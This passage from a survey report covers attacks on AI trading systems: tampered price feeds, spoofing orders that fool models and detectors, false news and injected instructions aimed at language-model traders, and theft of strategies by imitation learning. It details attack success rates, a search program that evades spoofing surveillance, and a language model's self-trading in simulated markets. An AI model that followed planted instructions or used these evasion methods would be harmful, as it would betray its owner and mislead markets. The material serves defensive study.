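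A pattern built for one model also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93–95% for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues think this is because the models shared the code that prepared their inputs. If they are right, popular data-preparation code could give many traders the same weakness even if their models differ.

An attacker would need control of the feed to produce this pattern and could not do it by trading alone. With that control, they could buy shares and then make the victims' models forecast a rise. Nehemya and colleagues did not simulate the trades, so the profit is unknown.

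*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on two reinforcement-learning traders, with full knowledge of their weights. The simpler one traded on Russian share prices, and altering its data at every opportunity changed its decision in 66% of attempts with one method and 41% with another. The second traded Bitcoin using the open-source framework TensorTrade, and only about 2% of attempts made it switch between buying, selling and waiting. However, it had 181 possible actions, and that 2% doesn't include changes in the size of a trade.

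Faghan and colleagues also tried delivering the latest data one step late. This attack requires no calculation or knowledge of the model, and it could reduce the traders' rewards. A staleness limit would detect the delay unless the attacker could also forge the timestamps.

In *Targeted Manipulation*, an undergraduate project at the University of Toronto, Luszczynski (2025) tried to change the direction of a forecast. He trained a neural network called N-HiTS on ten years of daily prices for S&P 500 companies. The model used 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. An attacker with full access to the model could double the forecast's slope, from a rise of about 3.4 cents a day to 6.8 cents, by changing each price by up to 2%.

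The average forecasting error rose only from $2.15 to $2.26, so an owner who monitored that figure would probably not notice the attack. But an attacker cannot change last month's closing prices by trading, so they would have to alter the victim's own copy. Many websites publish daily closing prices, so a 2% change is easy to find by comparing the copy with a published source. Luszczynski did not test whether anyone could profit from the false slope.

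Zhang and colleagues used eight datasets for their six pretrained models, covering subjects such as electricity use, weather, sales and births, but none contained market prices. An attacker with full access raised TimesFM's error by 15 to 49 times its normal level, depending on the dataset. The same attack raised the error of another model, UniTS, by at most about one and a half times its normal level. The changes to the input data were not tiny, since the largest budget let the attacker move every value by a full standard deviation in data with a variance of one.

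The models were most sensitive to the latest values in their input, which in a market are the ones an attacker can influence by trading. A longer input history made forecasts more accurate without an attack but gave an attacker more values to alter. When the attacker could change half the input, lengthening the input from 128 values to 512 increased the error more than sevenfold.

TimeMoE, another of the models, seemed to resist the attack that used full access, which raised its error by between 4% and 81%. But a simpler attack, which involved only trying inputs and observing the outputs, raised the error more on every dataset, by between 37% and 160%. The model's design probably interfered with the first attack's calculations without making the model much safer. Similarly, Goldblum and colleagues' LSTM was least affected by the calculated orders and most affected by the fixed pattern. An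 owner who tests a model with only one kind of attack can easily overestimate its safety.

### Spoofing

*Spoofing* means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone fills them. A spoofer who wants to sell 200 shares might first place a large order to buy at a slightly lower price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the large order.

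Orders placed to mislead a forecasting model are harder to defend against than a tampered feed, because the exchange did receive them and the feed reports them correctly. Verifying signatures or comparing two independent feeds therefore does not reveal the attack.

Spoofing is also risky for the spoofer. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) calculate its expected cost from fees and four possible events. The genuine order may fill, or the spoofer may have to complete it later at a worse price. The fake order may also fill, and the spoofer then has to get rid of the unwanted shares.

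Suppose a spoofer can sell 200 shares at $9.99 without spoofing and at $10.03 if the spoofing works, a gain of $8. The fake order is to buy 2,000 shares at $9.95. If it fills and the spoofer has to sell those shares at $9.90, the loss is $100. If the spoofing works 60% of the time, its expected gain is $4.80, so before fees it is profitable only if the fake order has less than a 4.8% chance of filling. Moving the fake order further from the best price reduces this chance but also makes the order less convincing.

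Fabre and Challet trained a small neural network on Bitcoin and ether orders from Coinbase to predict how each new order would affect the price over the next second. The predicted effect was greatest for orders of $50,000 or more placed within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. A Bitcoin order could also shift the forecast for ether, so a spoofer might place a fake order in one market and trade in another.

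They then ran the model on orders from December 4 to 7 and concluded that 31% of the large ones could have spoofed the market. (The paper's abstract gives the year as 2024, but its data section describes December 2022.) A genuine large order can move the price as much as a fake one, so these orders were not necessarily fake.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) measured the effect of spoofing orders in the ABIDES market simulator, with more than 1,100 simulated traders. A large order near the best price moved the market, but one six times as large had no greater effect within a second. Models in which the effect keeps growing with order size may therefore overstate a spoofer's profit.

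### When spoofing is also evasion, and why intent matters

Spoofing counts as adversarial evasion only if the fake order makes a trained model decide wrongly. Tampering with a feed is evasion but not spoofing, and so is placing misleading orders that the attacker is willing to have filled, like many of those in Ataiefard and Hemmati's simulation.

Goldblum and colleagues note that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in the United States. The ban covers futures and some other derivatives, while in share markets the authorities rely on general laws against manipulation and fraud. Whether an order is illegal depends mainly on whether the trader intended to cancel it when placing it, so one of two identical orders may be illegal and the other legal. Cancelling an order is weak evidence of that intent, because market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell, cancel most of their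 orders as prices change.

Prosecutors therefore look for evidence of what a trader intended. In the first US criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, a programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked for software whose large orders would act as decoys. If a trading agent learned the same behaviour by itself after its owner asked only for profit, there may be no such request, and whose intent counts is much less clear. Owners should check how their agents place and cancel orders before letting them trade.

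Language-model traders can set off alerts without trying to manipulate anything. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in a simulated market. Neither placed orders that matched the study's spoofing patterns, but Sonnet traded with itself, which can look like an attempt to create false activity, in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30.

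Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that surveillance would miss, and it refused in all 240 rounds. These refusals offer little protection, because a simple search program could find such a strategy.

### Detecting spoofers

Detection is mainly a job for exchanges and brokers, which know who placed each order. Nandi and colleagues wrote rules of the kind a broker might use, such as flagging a large order near the best price that a trader cancels soon after trading on the other side. The rules caught a fixed spoofing script in all 100 test sessions. A search program then tried 80 variations of the strategy and penalized any that set off an alert. In the simulated market that reacted most smoothly to fake orders, the strategy it found kept 81% of the script's gain without setting off any alerts.

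The simulated prices fluctuated less than real ones. On real Nasdaq prices, the strategies that had evaded the rules triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 test periods. After the search program was trained on real prices, alerts fell to three or four in 30, but its gain in the same smoothly reacting market fell by about 70%. Simple rules can therefore make spoofing much less profitable even if they miss some cases.

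A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 sessions of the strategies that had evaded the rules. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker but none of the 400 by smaller or slower honest traders, for an overall false-alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, if one session in a thousand involved spoofing, about 30 of every 31 alerts would be false.

The search program had not been set up to evade this detector. When it had to find strategies that evaded the rules, the learned detector and a third check together, it found none. But it searched only the narrow family of strategies that the detector was trained on, and a real spoofer could try something else.

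A broker can also cap a customer's total unfilled orders on each side of the book without guessing anyone's intent. A cap of twice the usual number of shares at the best price reduced the highest gain the searches found by 37–44%, but did not stop spoofing altogether. In a separate test, the cap and the other order checks together cut Sonnet's honest market-making trades by about 15%, though most of the rejections came from the other checks.

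With this cap in place, a rule that flags groups of orders totalling three times the usual number can never fire, so a broker can't tell from a lack of these alerts whether its customers are trying to spoof.

### Making a trading agent harder to fool

The owner of an agent usually cannot see who placed an order, so the agent needs its own protection. The best defence against a tampered feed is to compare it with a second, independent feed. In Nehemya and colleagues' test on lower-priced shares, the tampering changed the price by an average of 3.6 cents on a $141 share. A comparison could reveal this change if both feeds described the same moment, but when prices move quickly, small timing differences also produce mismatches.

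Programs that look for tampering in a single feed have done badly, even in tests that favoured them. Nehemya and colleagues gave two detectors the exact pattern the attacker would use. One missed most of the altered data, and the other raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Luszczynski's detectors were right 52% and 56% of the time on his two slope attacks, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker did not adapt to the detector in either study, and one who did would probably be harder to catch.

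*Adversarial training* adds manipulated examples, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to ignore the manipulation. In Nehemya and colleagues' test, making 40% of the retraining data adversarial reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary data from almost 70% to a little under 60%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over a coin toss. The attacker used the same pattern throughout and could not calculate a new one for the retrained model, so the protection may be weaker against an attacker who can.

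*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) describes a related method that trains a market maker against an opponent that controls conditions in a simulated market. This prepares the market maker for unfavourable markets, but not necessarily for fake orders.

Owners can also change how a model represents the order book. The weighted average that Goldblum and colleagues used is easy to distort because an order far from the best price counts as much as one close to it. Distant orders don't affect the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, so the extra 600 shares at $10.10 would not have moved it. But a bid for a single share at $10.00 would raise the small company's midpoint by half a cent and barely change the weighted average. A model that uses both measures could treat a disagreement between them as a warning.

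Giving less weight to distant orders is a partial defense against spoofing because it forces a spoofer to place fake orders where other traders are more likely to fill them. In one test by Nandi and colleagues, only orders within three price steps of the best price influenced the market. The search program still found profitable strategies that avoided the rules, although its gain fell by about a quarter in the market that reacted most smoothly.

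A model could also ignore orders until they have been in the order book for a second or two, or give more weight to completed trades, which cost money to fake. Either change would make it slower to react to genuine changes in demand, a serious drawback for a fast trader.

In principle, the strongest protection is a *guaranteed error bound*, a proof that no change within the budget can move the forecast by more than a stated amount. For the simple model with 100 weights, one-cent changes cannot move the forecast by more than 10 cents. An attack of that size therefore cannot turn a forecast rise of 15 cents into a forecast fall, but it could reverse a forecast rise of 4 cents, so a cautious agent would not trade on the smaller forecast.

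The drawback is that the agent passes up many genuine opportunities. Bounds are also harder to calculate for neural networks, and are often so loose that the agent would hardly ever trade. Zhang and colleagues suggest guaranteed bounds only as future work, and none of the trading studies above tested them. For an order book, the budget would have to be an amount of money, and the guarantee would not hold against an attacker who had more.

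## False news and injected instructions against language-model traders

An attacker can mislead a language-model trader through the text it reads, without placing orders or tampering with its price feed, and one sentence may be enough.

*Prompt injection* is text planted in a language model's input to give it new instructions. *Information injection* plants false evidence without adding instructions. Suppose an owner has told an agent to sell its shares in a small company after serious bad news. A prompt injection might be a social-media post that tells any AI system reading it to ignore its rules and sell. An information injection might be a post falsely claiming that the company has lost its largest customer. The agent would have to break its owner's rules to obey the first post, but it would be following them if it believed the second and sold.

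Most published defences look for text that resembles an instruction, so they miss false news that looks ordinary. A better text filter would not solve this because, as Wang and Saxena point out, false reports can look just like true ones, and a filter that cannot tell them apart can block more false reports only by also blocking more true ones.

### The October 2026 benchmark

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), Wang and Saxena tried both kinds of attack on the same trading agent. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, followed price trends, and read daily prices, technical indicators and news for 15 US stocks. The study covered about 10,000 decisions. For the main comparison, they tested 25 pieces of false information and 20 injected instructions, ten times each on every stock. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares.

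False information succeeded in 62% of runs and injected instructions in 14%.

| Planted text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **False information** | |
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague change in sentiment | 50.7% |
| **Injected instructions** | |
| False authority over the agent | 22.8% |
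| Commands to change its behaviour | 16.9% |
| Attempts to bypass its limits | 8.9% |
| Attempts to misuse its tools | 6.7% |

Random variation does not explain these results, since the agent made the same decision in all 150 runs without planted text. But the comparison was slightly biased against injected instructions. The agent had no tools, so attempts to make it misuse tools could not work as intended, and excluding those attempts raises the average for injected instructions to 16%. The one-sided evidence also included a direction to decide on that evidence alone, so it was partly an instruction itself.

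More importantly, the planted text came after the real news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. Removing the label and moving the text to the top raised the success rate of a selection of false reports from 34% to 60%. Wang and Saxena do not report the same test for injected instructions, so such instructions might also work better in a real feed.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap. It tested a team of agents modelled on TradingAgents, using data on Bitcoin and four large technology stocks from the first quarter of 2026. Replacing 10% of the news articles with false ones succeeded on 19–22% of the days when the attack could have changed the decision. Adding instructions to 10% of the social-media posts succeeded on 24–30% of such days, but the difference was not statistically significant. False news is clearly a serious threat, but an owner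 should not assume that injected instructions are a minor one.

### What made false news succeed

Two of Wang and Saxena's false reports, each about 30 words long, changed the agent's decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned over inflated revenue. With only 15 stocks tested, the true rate across stocks could plausibly be as low as 78%.

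When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. They tested each version only five times on a single stock, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Describing claims as unconfirmed cut success by 60–80%. True breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so an agent that ignored reports with these features would miss real events.

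The attacks' success also depended on the agent's current position and plans. Invented indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent was otherwise going to do nothing, but only 12% of the time when it was going to buy, because the real indicators already favoured buying. Specific false events succeeded 69% and 100% of the time, respectively. In a separate test, no attack changed the decision when the agent already owned the stock, but this is not evidence of safety because the agent was about to sell anyway.

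The attack's success rate also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In a test on five stocks, telling the agent to trade cautiously rather than aggressively reduced the average rate from 70% to 28%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held off buying, where the rate fell to zero. On the two it was going to buy, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time against the cautious agent.

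The agent was better at checking which company a report was about. A false report that named a different company changed its decision only 7% of the time, mostly when the two companies were in related businesses.

False regulatory news succeeded in 67% of runs and vague market narratives in 26%. A false report of good earnings succeeded more often than one of bad earnings (71% versus 22%), probably because an agent that owns no shares has nothing to sell. When an attack based on a specific type of event succeeded, the agent took the action the attacker wanted 87% of the time.

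### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest attacks on two more capable models from OpenAI, using five stocks and three runs of each attack.

| Model | False events | Sentiment | Invented indicators | Several sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

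The average counts false events twice because two of the five attacks used them. GPT-4o resisted invented indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its input, but it had nothing to check a false event against.

GPT-5 was no safer than GPT-4o on average, though it failed in different cases. The false events never changed its decision on Apple or Microsoft, where it held no shares. On the three stocks it already held, they succeeded in 33–100% of runs, depending on the stock. The 45% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 75 runs.

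The study also tested its 12 strongest false event reports on models from three companies, placing each report among the real headlines without a warning label. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% against GPT-4o-mini, 70% against GPT-4.1-mini and 72% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With the warning label, the success rate against Claude was 0%, so a test that labels its attacks can miss a model's vulnerability to unlabeled ones.

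The study did not test GPT-6 Sol, the current default in TradingAgents, or the leading models of late 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These models may do better, especially if they can search for confirmation, which the test agent could not. But newer models are not necessarily safe. The same researchers tested three models from 2026 on the fake Emulex release, and all three sold.

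### Headlines with invisible changes

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested two attacks that leave a headline looking normal to a person. In one, they replaced Latin letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters so that the software would not recognise the company. In the other, they added negative words and used web formatting to hide them in a browser, though a program still reads them.

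The attacks were tested on a system that traded ten large US stocks over 14 months. It combined a price forecast with FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text. Without an attack, it earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that did not read news. In each test, the attacker altered the headlines about one company on one day.

The lookalike letters hid the company's name in 99% of headlines and cut the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The hidden words reversed the apparent tone of 66% of headlines and cut the return by 3.2 points. The largest loss was 17.7 points for both attacks, and the largest gain was 4.6 points.

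The average losses are surprisingly large: a single day of lookalike letters cost about a third of what reading the news had added over 14 months. One changed trade altered the money available for every later trade, so the simulation may have exaggerated the effect of any disturbance. Comparing the attacks with harmless random changes would help show how much of the loss was due to the attacks themselves.

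These attacks are much easier to filter than ordinary false news because they leave traces in the text. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a program that changes the Cyrillic letters back before the model reads them. It stopped every lookalike attack they tried and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, but an attacker could switch to other characters. Owners can't assume their software already does this, because of the four popular web-scraping libraries the researchers checked, three kept the hidden text and none corrected lookalike letters by default. An owner can also compare the raw text of a headline with what a browser displays and reject the headline if the two differ.

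### Changed decisions and lost money

An attacker who changes the direction of an agent's trades does not always cost the victim money, because the result still depends on the market. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A persistent campaign of false bad news cost the agent an average of $309, while a campaign of false good news left it $1,309 better off, largely because one stock rose sharply.

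Na and colleagues found a similar mismatch between changed decisions and financial losses. Their most successful attack, which gave false instructions to the agent that made the final decision, changed 97% of decisions. The median effect on a $100,000 portfolio was zero, and the average was a loss of $43 per attempt. An instruction to sell, for example, has no effect on a portfolio that is already in cash.

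*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how false news affects returns by simulating a month of trading in about 100 Nasdaq shares, without trading costs. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% without news and 5.3% with coordinated false news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with false news, but the paper gives no result for it with genuine news, so the effect of the attack on it is unknown.

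*TradeTrap* also uses "prompt injection" to mean editing the agent's own instructions, which is more powerful than planting a post but requires access to the owner's system. This attack reduced the first agent's return from 7.8% to 0.9%. The worst result, a 61% loss, came from giving the fixed-sequence agent a false record of its holdings, which made it keep selling shares it did not have.

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted social-media posts about Apple in a simulation of November 2021. The attacker wrote between 15% and 75% of the posts the agent read. A steady stream of negative posts cut a single agent's return for the month by 5–6 percentage points, whatever the attacker's share of posts. Random positive and negative posts did little harm to a team of agents.

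They also measured how much the posts shifted the agents' forecasts and changed the *Sharpe ratio*, which is return divided by volatility. In several tests of teams, the Sharpe ratio improved under attack, which suggests that one month of data on one stock is too little to measure it reliably. If Apple's price had fallen that month, the negative posts might have saved the agent money.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, made small changes to real financial news, such as altering a figure or the stated cause of a price move. Their program then favoured the types of change that had worked before. It changed 26.7% of an agent's decisions about Bitcoin. However, 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, and the attacker could also add biases such as overconfidence to the agent's instructions. An attacker who could only post in public might do worse. (*AI Agent Observability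 in Finance* describes the 69% as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision, which is a different measure.)

| Study | What it measured | Main result for false text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% of runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Any change in the decision | 26.7% of decisions |
| Na and colleagues | A switch to the attacker's chosen action, on days when the agent would have done something else | 19–22% of those days |
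| Rizvani and colleagues | Return lost over 14 months | 3.2–3.7 points on average |
| Yan and colleagues | Return over one month | Fell from 11.6% to 5.3% |
| Sua and colleagues | Shift in forecasts, return and Sharpe ratio over one month | Single agent's return fell by 5–6 points |

The studies behind the 62% and the 19–22% define success differently, so the figures don't show that one agent was three times as easy to fool as another. Wang and Saxena count an attack as a success if it makes an agent hold instead of buy, but Na and colleagues count that result as a failure if the attacker wanted the agent to sell.

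### Debate, voting and review

Several agents working together might catch a false report that would fool a single agent. Wang and Saxena tested this with eight stocks and one text for each of their five types of false information.

| Design | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
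| Three analysts report to a reviewer, who reports to a trader | 9% |

The last design is a form of *hierarchical review*. The attack succeeded against it about 10% of the time when the researchers compared each decision with what the same team would have done without the attack. By that measure, the attack's success rate against debate rose to 84%.

The false claim appeared in at least one agent's output in every run of all three team designs. In the debate design, the analysts seemed to agree on the claim, and the trader acted on their agreement. With hierarchical review, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing.

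The 9% may not apply to other systems. Na and colleagues tested a similar design, in which three analysts report to one decision-maker. With GPT-4.1, false news produced the decision the attacker wanted on 6% of eligible days when that decision was to sell and 24% when it was to buy. With Qwen3, an open-weights model, the rates were 17% and 67%.

Voting was even less consistent. With GPT-4.1, false news aimed at one of three analysts succeeded on under 1% of eligible days when the attacker's goal was to make the system sell, but on 44% when it was to make the system buy. On about 45% of the days in the buying test, at least one of the other analysts already voted to buy, so misleading one analyst was enough to make a majority. When the attacker reached two analysts, the success rate rose to 69%.

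In the simulation by Sua and colleagues, the best designs kept the loss to about one percentage point. One had separate coordinators for the optimistic and pessimistic cases, and a third agent that combined their reports. This design may have worked better than Wang and Saxena's debate because only the social-media analyst read the false posts, while the other two analysts had clean data. In the debate, all the analysts worked from the same feed.

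A reviewer also doesn't help if the attacker can reach it directly. In the test by Na and colleagues, false instructions to the final risk manager succeeded on 96–99% of eligible days.

### Limiting the number of headlines

In a test on three stocks, Wang and Saxena mixed one false report with between 12 and 240 other headlines, and the attack succeeded every time. Reading more or fewer headlines within that range did not protect the agent. The other headlines were general market commentary, though, so the test does not show what would happen if the agent also read reports that contradicted the false one.

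Limiting posts from any one source could still help against an attacker who relies on a large number of false posts. In Sua and colleagues' standard team, the loss grew from 0.6 percentage points when 15% of the posts were false to 4.4 points when 75% were. The effect was weaker in Na and colleagues' test, where increasing the share of false articles from 10% to 80% raised the attack's success rate from 19% to 31%.

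### Separating text from the tools that place orders

In a safer design, the model that reads news has no access to the broker. It can only fill in a short form with fields such as the company, the type of event and the source. Ordinary code checks the form, and a separate component uses the form and market data to decide on a trade. If a post tells the model to buy 10,000 shares, the model can't pass that order on because the form has no field for it.

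Having one component read the news and fill in a form for a second component that trades should help against injected instructions, but a false report can still fit the form. If a report falsely claimed that a company had lost its largest customer, the first component would enter the company's name and "lost largest customer", and the second would sell. An injected instruction could also cause the first component to enter a false event.

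None of the studies above tested this separation. Sua and colleagues suggest separating instructions from data and restricting access to tools as future work. Mao and colleagues recommend controls on payment authorisation as one layer of defence. Separation is still worth having because it limits what a hijacked reader can do, even when a false report goes undetected.

### Delay and missed news

Wang and Saxena recommend checking claims against independent feeds but did not test this. The three analysts in their hierarchical design read the same feed, so their agreement did not independently confirm a claim. Wang and Saxena also suggest acting only on claims that a company has officially filed or signed, and requiring stronger evidence for larger trades.

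All of these defenses take time or miss some true news. Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage from a news report lasts from seconds to minutes. If each model call takes five seconds, a single agent can decide in five seconds, but the hierarchical team needs at least 15, even if its three analysts work at the same time. Waiting for a second news source may take much longer, and a company may not file anything for days.

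It is harder to judge how often hierarchical review makes the team ignore true news. Wang and Saxena put its false-alarm rate at about 0%, because on ordinary news the team made the same decisions as the single agent for all eight stocks. However, only one of those decisions was a trade, and the test did not include true reports of dramatic events. By their own argument, a true report of an arrest could look exactly like the false one. A team that ignores nine out of ten false reports may therefore ignore many true ones as well.

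Suppose a filter blocks 90% of false reports and 20% of true ones. Acting on a false report costs $10, and missing a true one costs $5. The value of the filter depends on how many reports are false:

| False reports per 100 | Losses avoided | Cost of missed news | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $99 | $90 loss |
| 10 | $90 | $90 | Break even |
| 20 | $180 | $80 | $100 gain |

The same filter could therefore be worth using on anonymous social-media posts but not on company filings. An attacker can also post more false reports after learning that agents trust a source, so an estimate of how often they appear may be too low if it comes from a quiet month.

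Limiting how much the agent can trade on one unconfirmed report reduces the damage from false news while preserving some of the benefit of acting early on true news. If the agent may sell only a fifth of its shares before a second source confirms the news, a false report does about a fifth of the damage. The limit has to apply to the total traded on unconfirmed reports for each stock, or an attacker could get around it by posting five reports.

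To choose these limits, an owner needs to know which reports led to which trades and how many of those reports proved false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies of manipulated inputs do not record which items each decision used and where they came from. An agent can save this information with every order, along with the reports it ignored.

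## Theft of trading models and strategies

The attacks described so far make an agent trade badly, but model theft leaves it working normally, so its owner may not notice the theft until someone else starts making the same trades a moment earlier.

### Three ways to take a strategy

The most direct way to steal a trading system is to copy its files. For a conventional forecaster, these are the source code and the weights. A language-model trader usually runs on a rented model, so its owner's secrets are the prompt, the surrounding code and the trader's saved notes, which may all be small enough to send in one email.

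Someone who cannot reach the model's files can try to copy the model by sending it many inputs and recording its outputs. This is possible with services that sell trading signals or let customers try a model on their own data. A firm that trades only its own money has no reason to give outsiders this access.

The third way to steal a strategy is to infer it from its trades. Most exchanges publish trades without names, so an outsider sees the victim's trades mixed with everyone else's, but the victim's broker can tell which are the victim's. On a public blockchain, anyone can pick out one account's trades, because each trade carries the address of the account that made it. A stolen key to the victim's broker account also reveals its past orders, even if the key is read-only.

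### Where theft begins

Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out. The law bans acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. It expressly allows independent discovery and *reverse engineering* (working out how something functions by studying it). For example, a trader who notices from public prices that somebody sells every Tuesday afternoon, and starts doing the same, has not stolen a trade secret.

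The law is less clear about copying a model by querying it. A service's terms may forbid customers from training a competing model on its answers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. The owner of a trading service could make a similar argument against someone who sends it millions of queries.

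Employees who leave may take their general skill and experience with them, but not their employer's secrets. The two are hard to separate in a person's memory. *Quant Firm's $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case* (Dolmetsch, 2025) quotes Ernest Chan, a veteran quantitative trader, as saying that traders who change firms often take only a concept, which nobody can stop them from using.

Financial planners who had joined a rival firm rebuilt partial lists of their old clients from memory, and in June 2026 a federal court in Kansas ruled that these lists were not trade secrets. According to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), the lists began as names only, and the former employer had no master list and had failed to sue many employees who left earlier and broke their agreements. It also had not shown that the partial lists were valuable by themselves. A court could treat a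 remembered formula for predicting prices differently, because the formula may be very valuable by itself.

### How to imitate a model

Copying a model from its behaviour is called *model extraction*, and one way to do it is *imitation learning*, a technique that researchers first developed to teach machines from human demonstrations. It has three steps:

1. Collect pairs of situations and actions. A situation might be the last hour of prices, and the action "sell".
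2. Train a new model to output the same action in each situation.
3. Compare the copy with the original in situations that were not in the training data.

A thief with 5,000 recorded decisions might train a copy of the model on the first 4,000 and test it on the last 1,000. Choosing the test cases at random would make the copy look better than it is, because neighbouring minutes are nearly identical and would appear in both sets.

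The thief may not have all the information the agent uses. If an agent sells after bad news on Monday but does nothing after similar news on Tuesday, it may have no shares left. A thief who records every trade can add up the trades to work out the agent's holdings, but cannot recover a private data feed that way.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, define a successful copy by two conditions:

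| expected reward of original − expected reward of copy | ≤ δ

expected distance between their actions ≤ ξ

A copied model has *accuracy* if it performs as well as the original, and *fidelity* if it does the same things, including making the same mistakes. A thief who wants profit needs only accuracy, but one who wants to practise attacks on the copy needs fidelity.

A high fidelity score can be misleading in trading. If an agent holds in 97% of cases, a model that always holds agrees with it 97% of the time but is worthless as a copy. Evaluators should therefore measure agreement separately for the cases in which the original buys or sells.

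### How much each answer reveals

An answer of buy, sell or hold reveals on average at most log₂(3) bits of information, about 1.58, and it reveals that much only if all three answers are equally likely. If the agent holds 98% of the time and buys and sells 1% of the time each, an answer reveals about 0.16 bits on average.

A small neural network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each contains 3.2 million bits. If the weights could take any values, a thief would need at least 2 million answers to recover them all. Even that would not be enough in practice because, as Chen and colleagues point out, different weights can produce the same outputs. But the thief only needs to copy the network's behaviour, which is often much simpler than its weights.

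Suppose an agent sells when the price falls a certain percentage below its hourly average. A thief knows this rule but not the percentage, which could be any of 1,000 values. If the thief can choose the agent's inputs and see whether it sells, each query can halve the remaining range, so the thief can find the exact value in ten queries.

A thief who can only watch must wait for revealing situations to occur. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of random observations that is always enough:

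*n* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/*q*)) / ε

*N* is the number of strategies the agent might be using, ε is the share of situations in which the copy may act differently from the agent, and *q* is the accepted risk of getting a worse copy. With a million possible strategies, ε = 1% and *q* = 5%, the thief needs about 1,700 observations, which takes less than five trading days at one decision a minute. With a trillion possible strategies, the thief still needs only about 3,100 observations.

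The formula assumes that the real strategy is one of the *N* candidates, that it never changes, and that the thief sees all of its inputs. It also assumes that the observations are independent, but consecutive minutes of trading are not, so a real thief would need more observations. If the agent makes most of its money on a few unusual days, those days could fall within the 1% that the copy gets wrong.

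### Two early experiments

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied three programs that play CartPole, a simple game of moving a cart to keep a pole upright. Each program had learned the game by a different method (DQN, A2C or PPO2). They trained the copies on 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 recorded observations of each program, then used the copies to plan two attacks on the originals.

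In the first attack, another program used the copy to learn when to falsify the original's observations. An average of six to eleven false observations per game made the originals lose between 478 and 491 of a possible 500 points. Copies made from 1,000 observations were almost as useful as those made from 5,000.

In the second, they calculated small changes to the input that altered the copy's decision, then tried the same changes on the original. The number of observations mattered much more here. The table shows how many times per 500-step game these changes also altered the original's decision.

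| Observations | DQN | A2C | PPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

The copies learned from the recordings and by practising in the game itself, but nobody has an exact replica of a market to practise in. The attacker could also see the original's reward at every step.

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker only the situations a model faced and the actions it chose. Models trained by different methods behave differently, so the attack first uses a neural network to predict the training method from the sequence of actions. It then trains the copy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's. The copies could perform as well as the originals, with a fidelity of up to 97%. They also made later attacks on the originals more successful.

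Neither experiment used a real or simulated trading system. The experiments are good evidence that someone can copy a decision-making program by watching it, but they don't show how many trades a thief would have to observe to copy a profitable strategy. In the closest trading experiment described earlier, Ataiefard and Hemmati's attacker saw its victims' decisions in a simulated market, but its goal was to mislead the victims rather than copy their strategies.

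### The Headlands prosecution

The most important current case involves copied files. In January 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Richard Ho, a former trader at the Chicago firm Headlands Technologies, with stealing trade secrets. Ho pleaded not guilty and faces up to ten years in prison if convicted.

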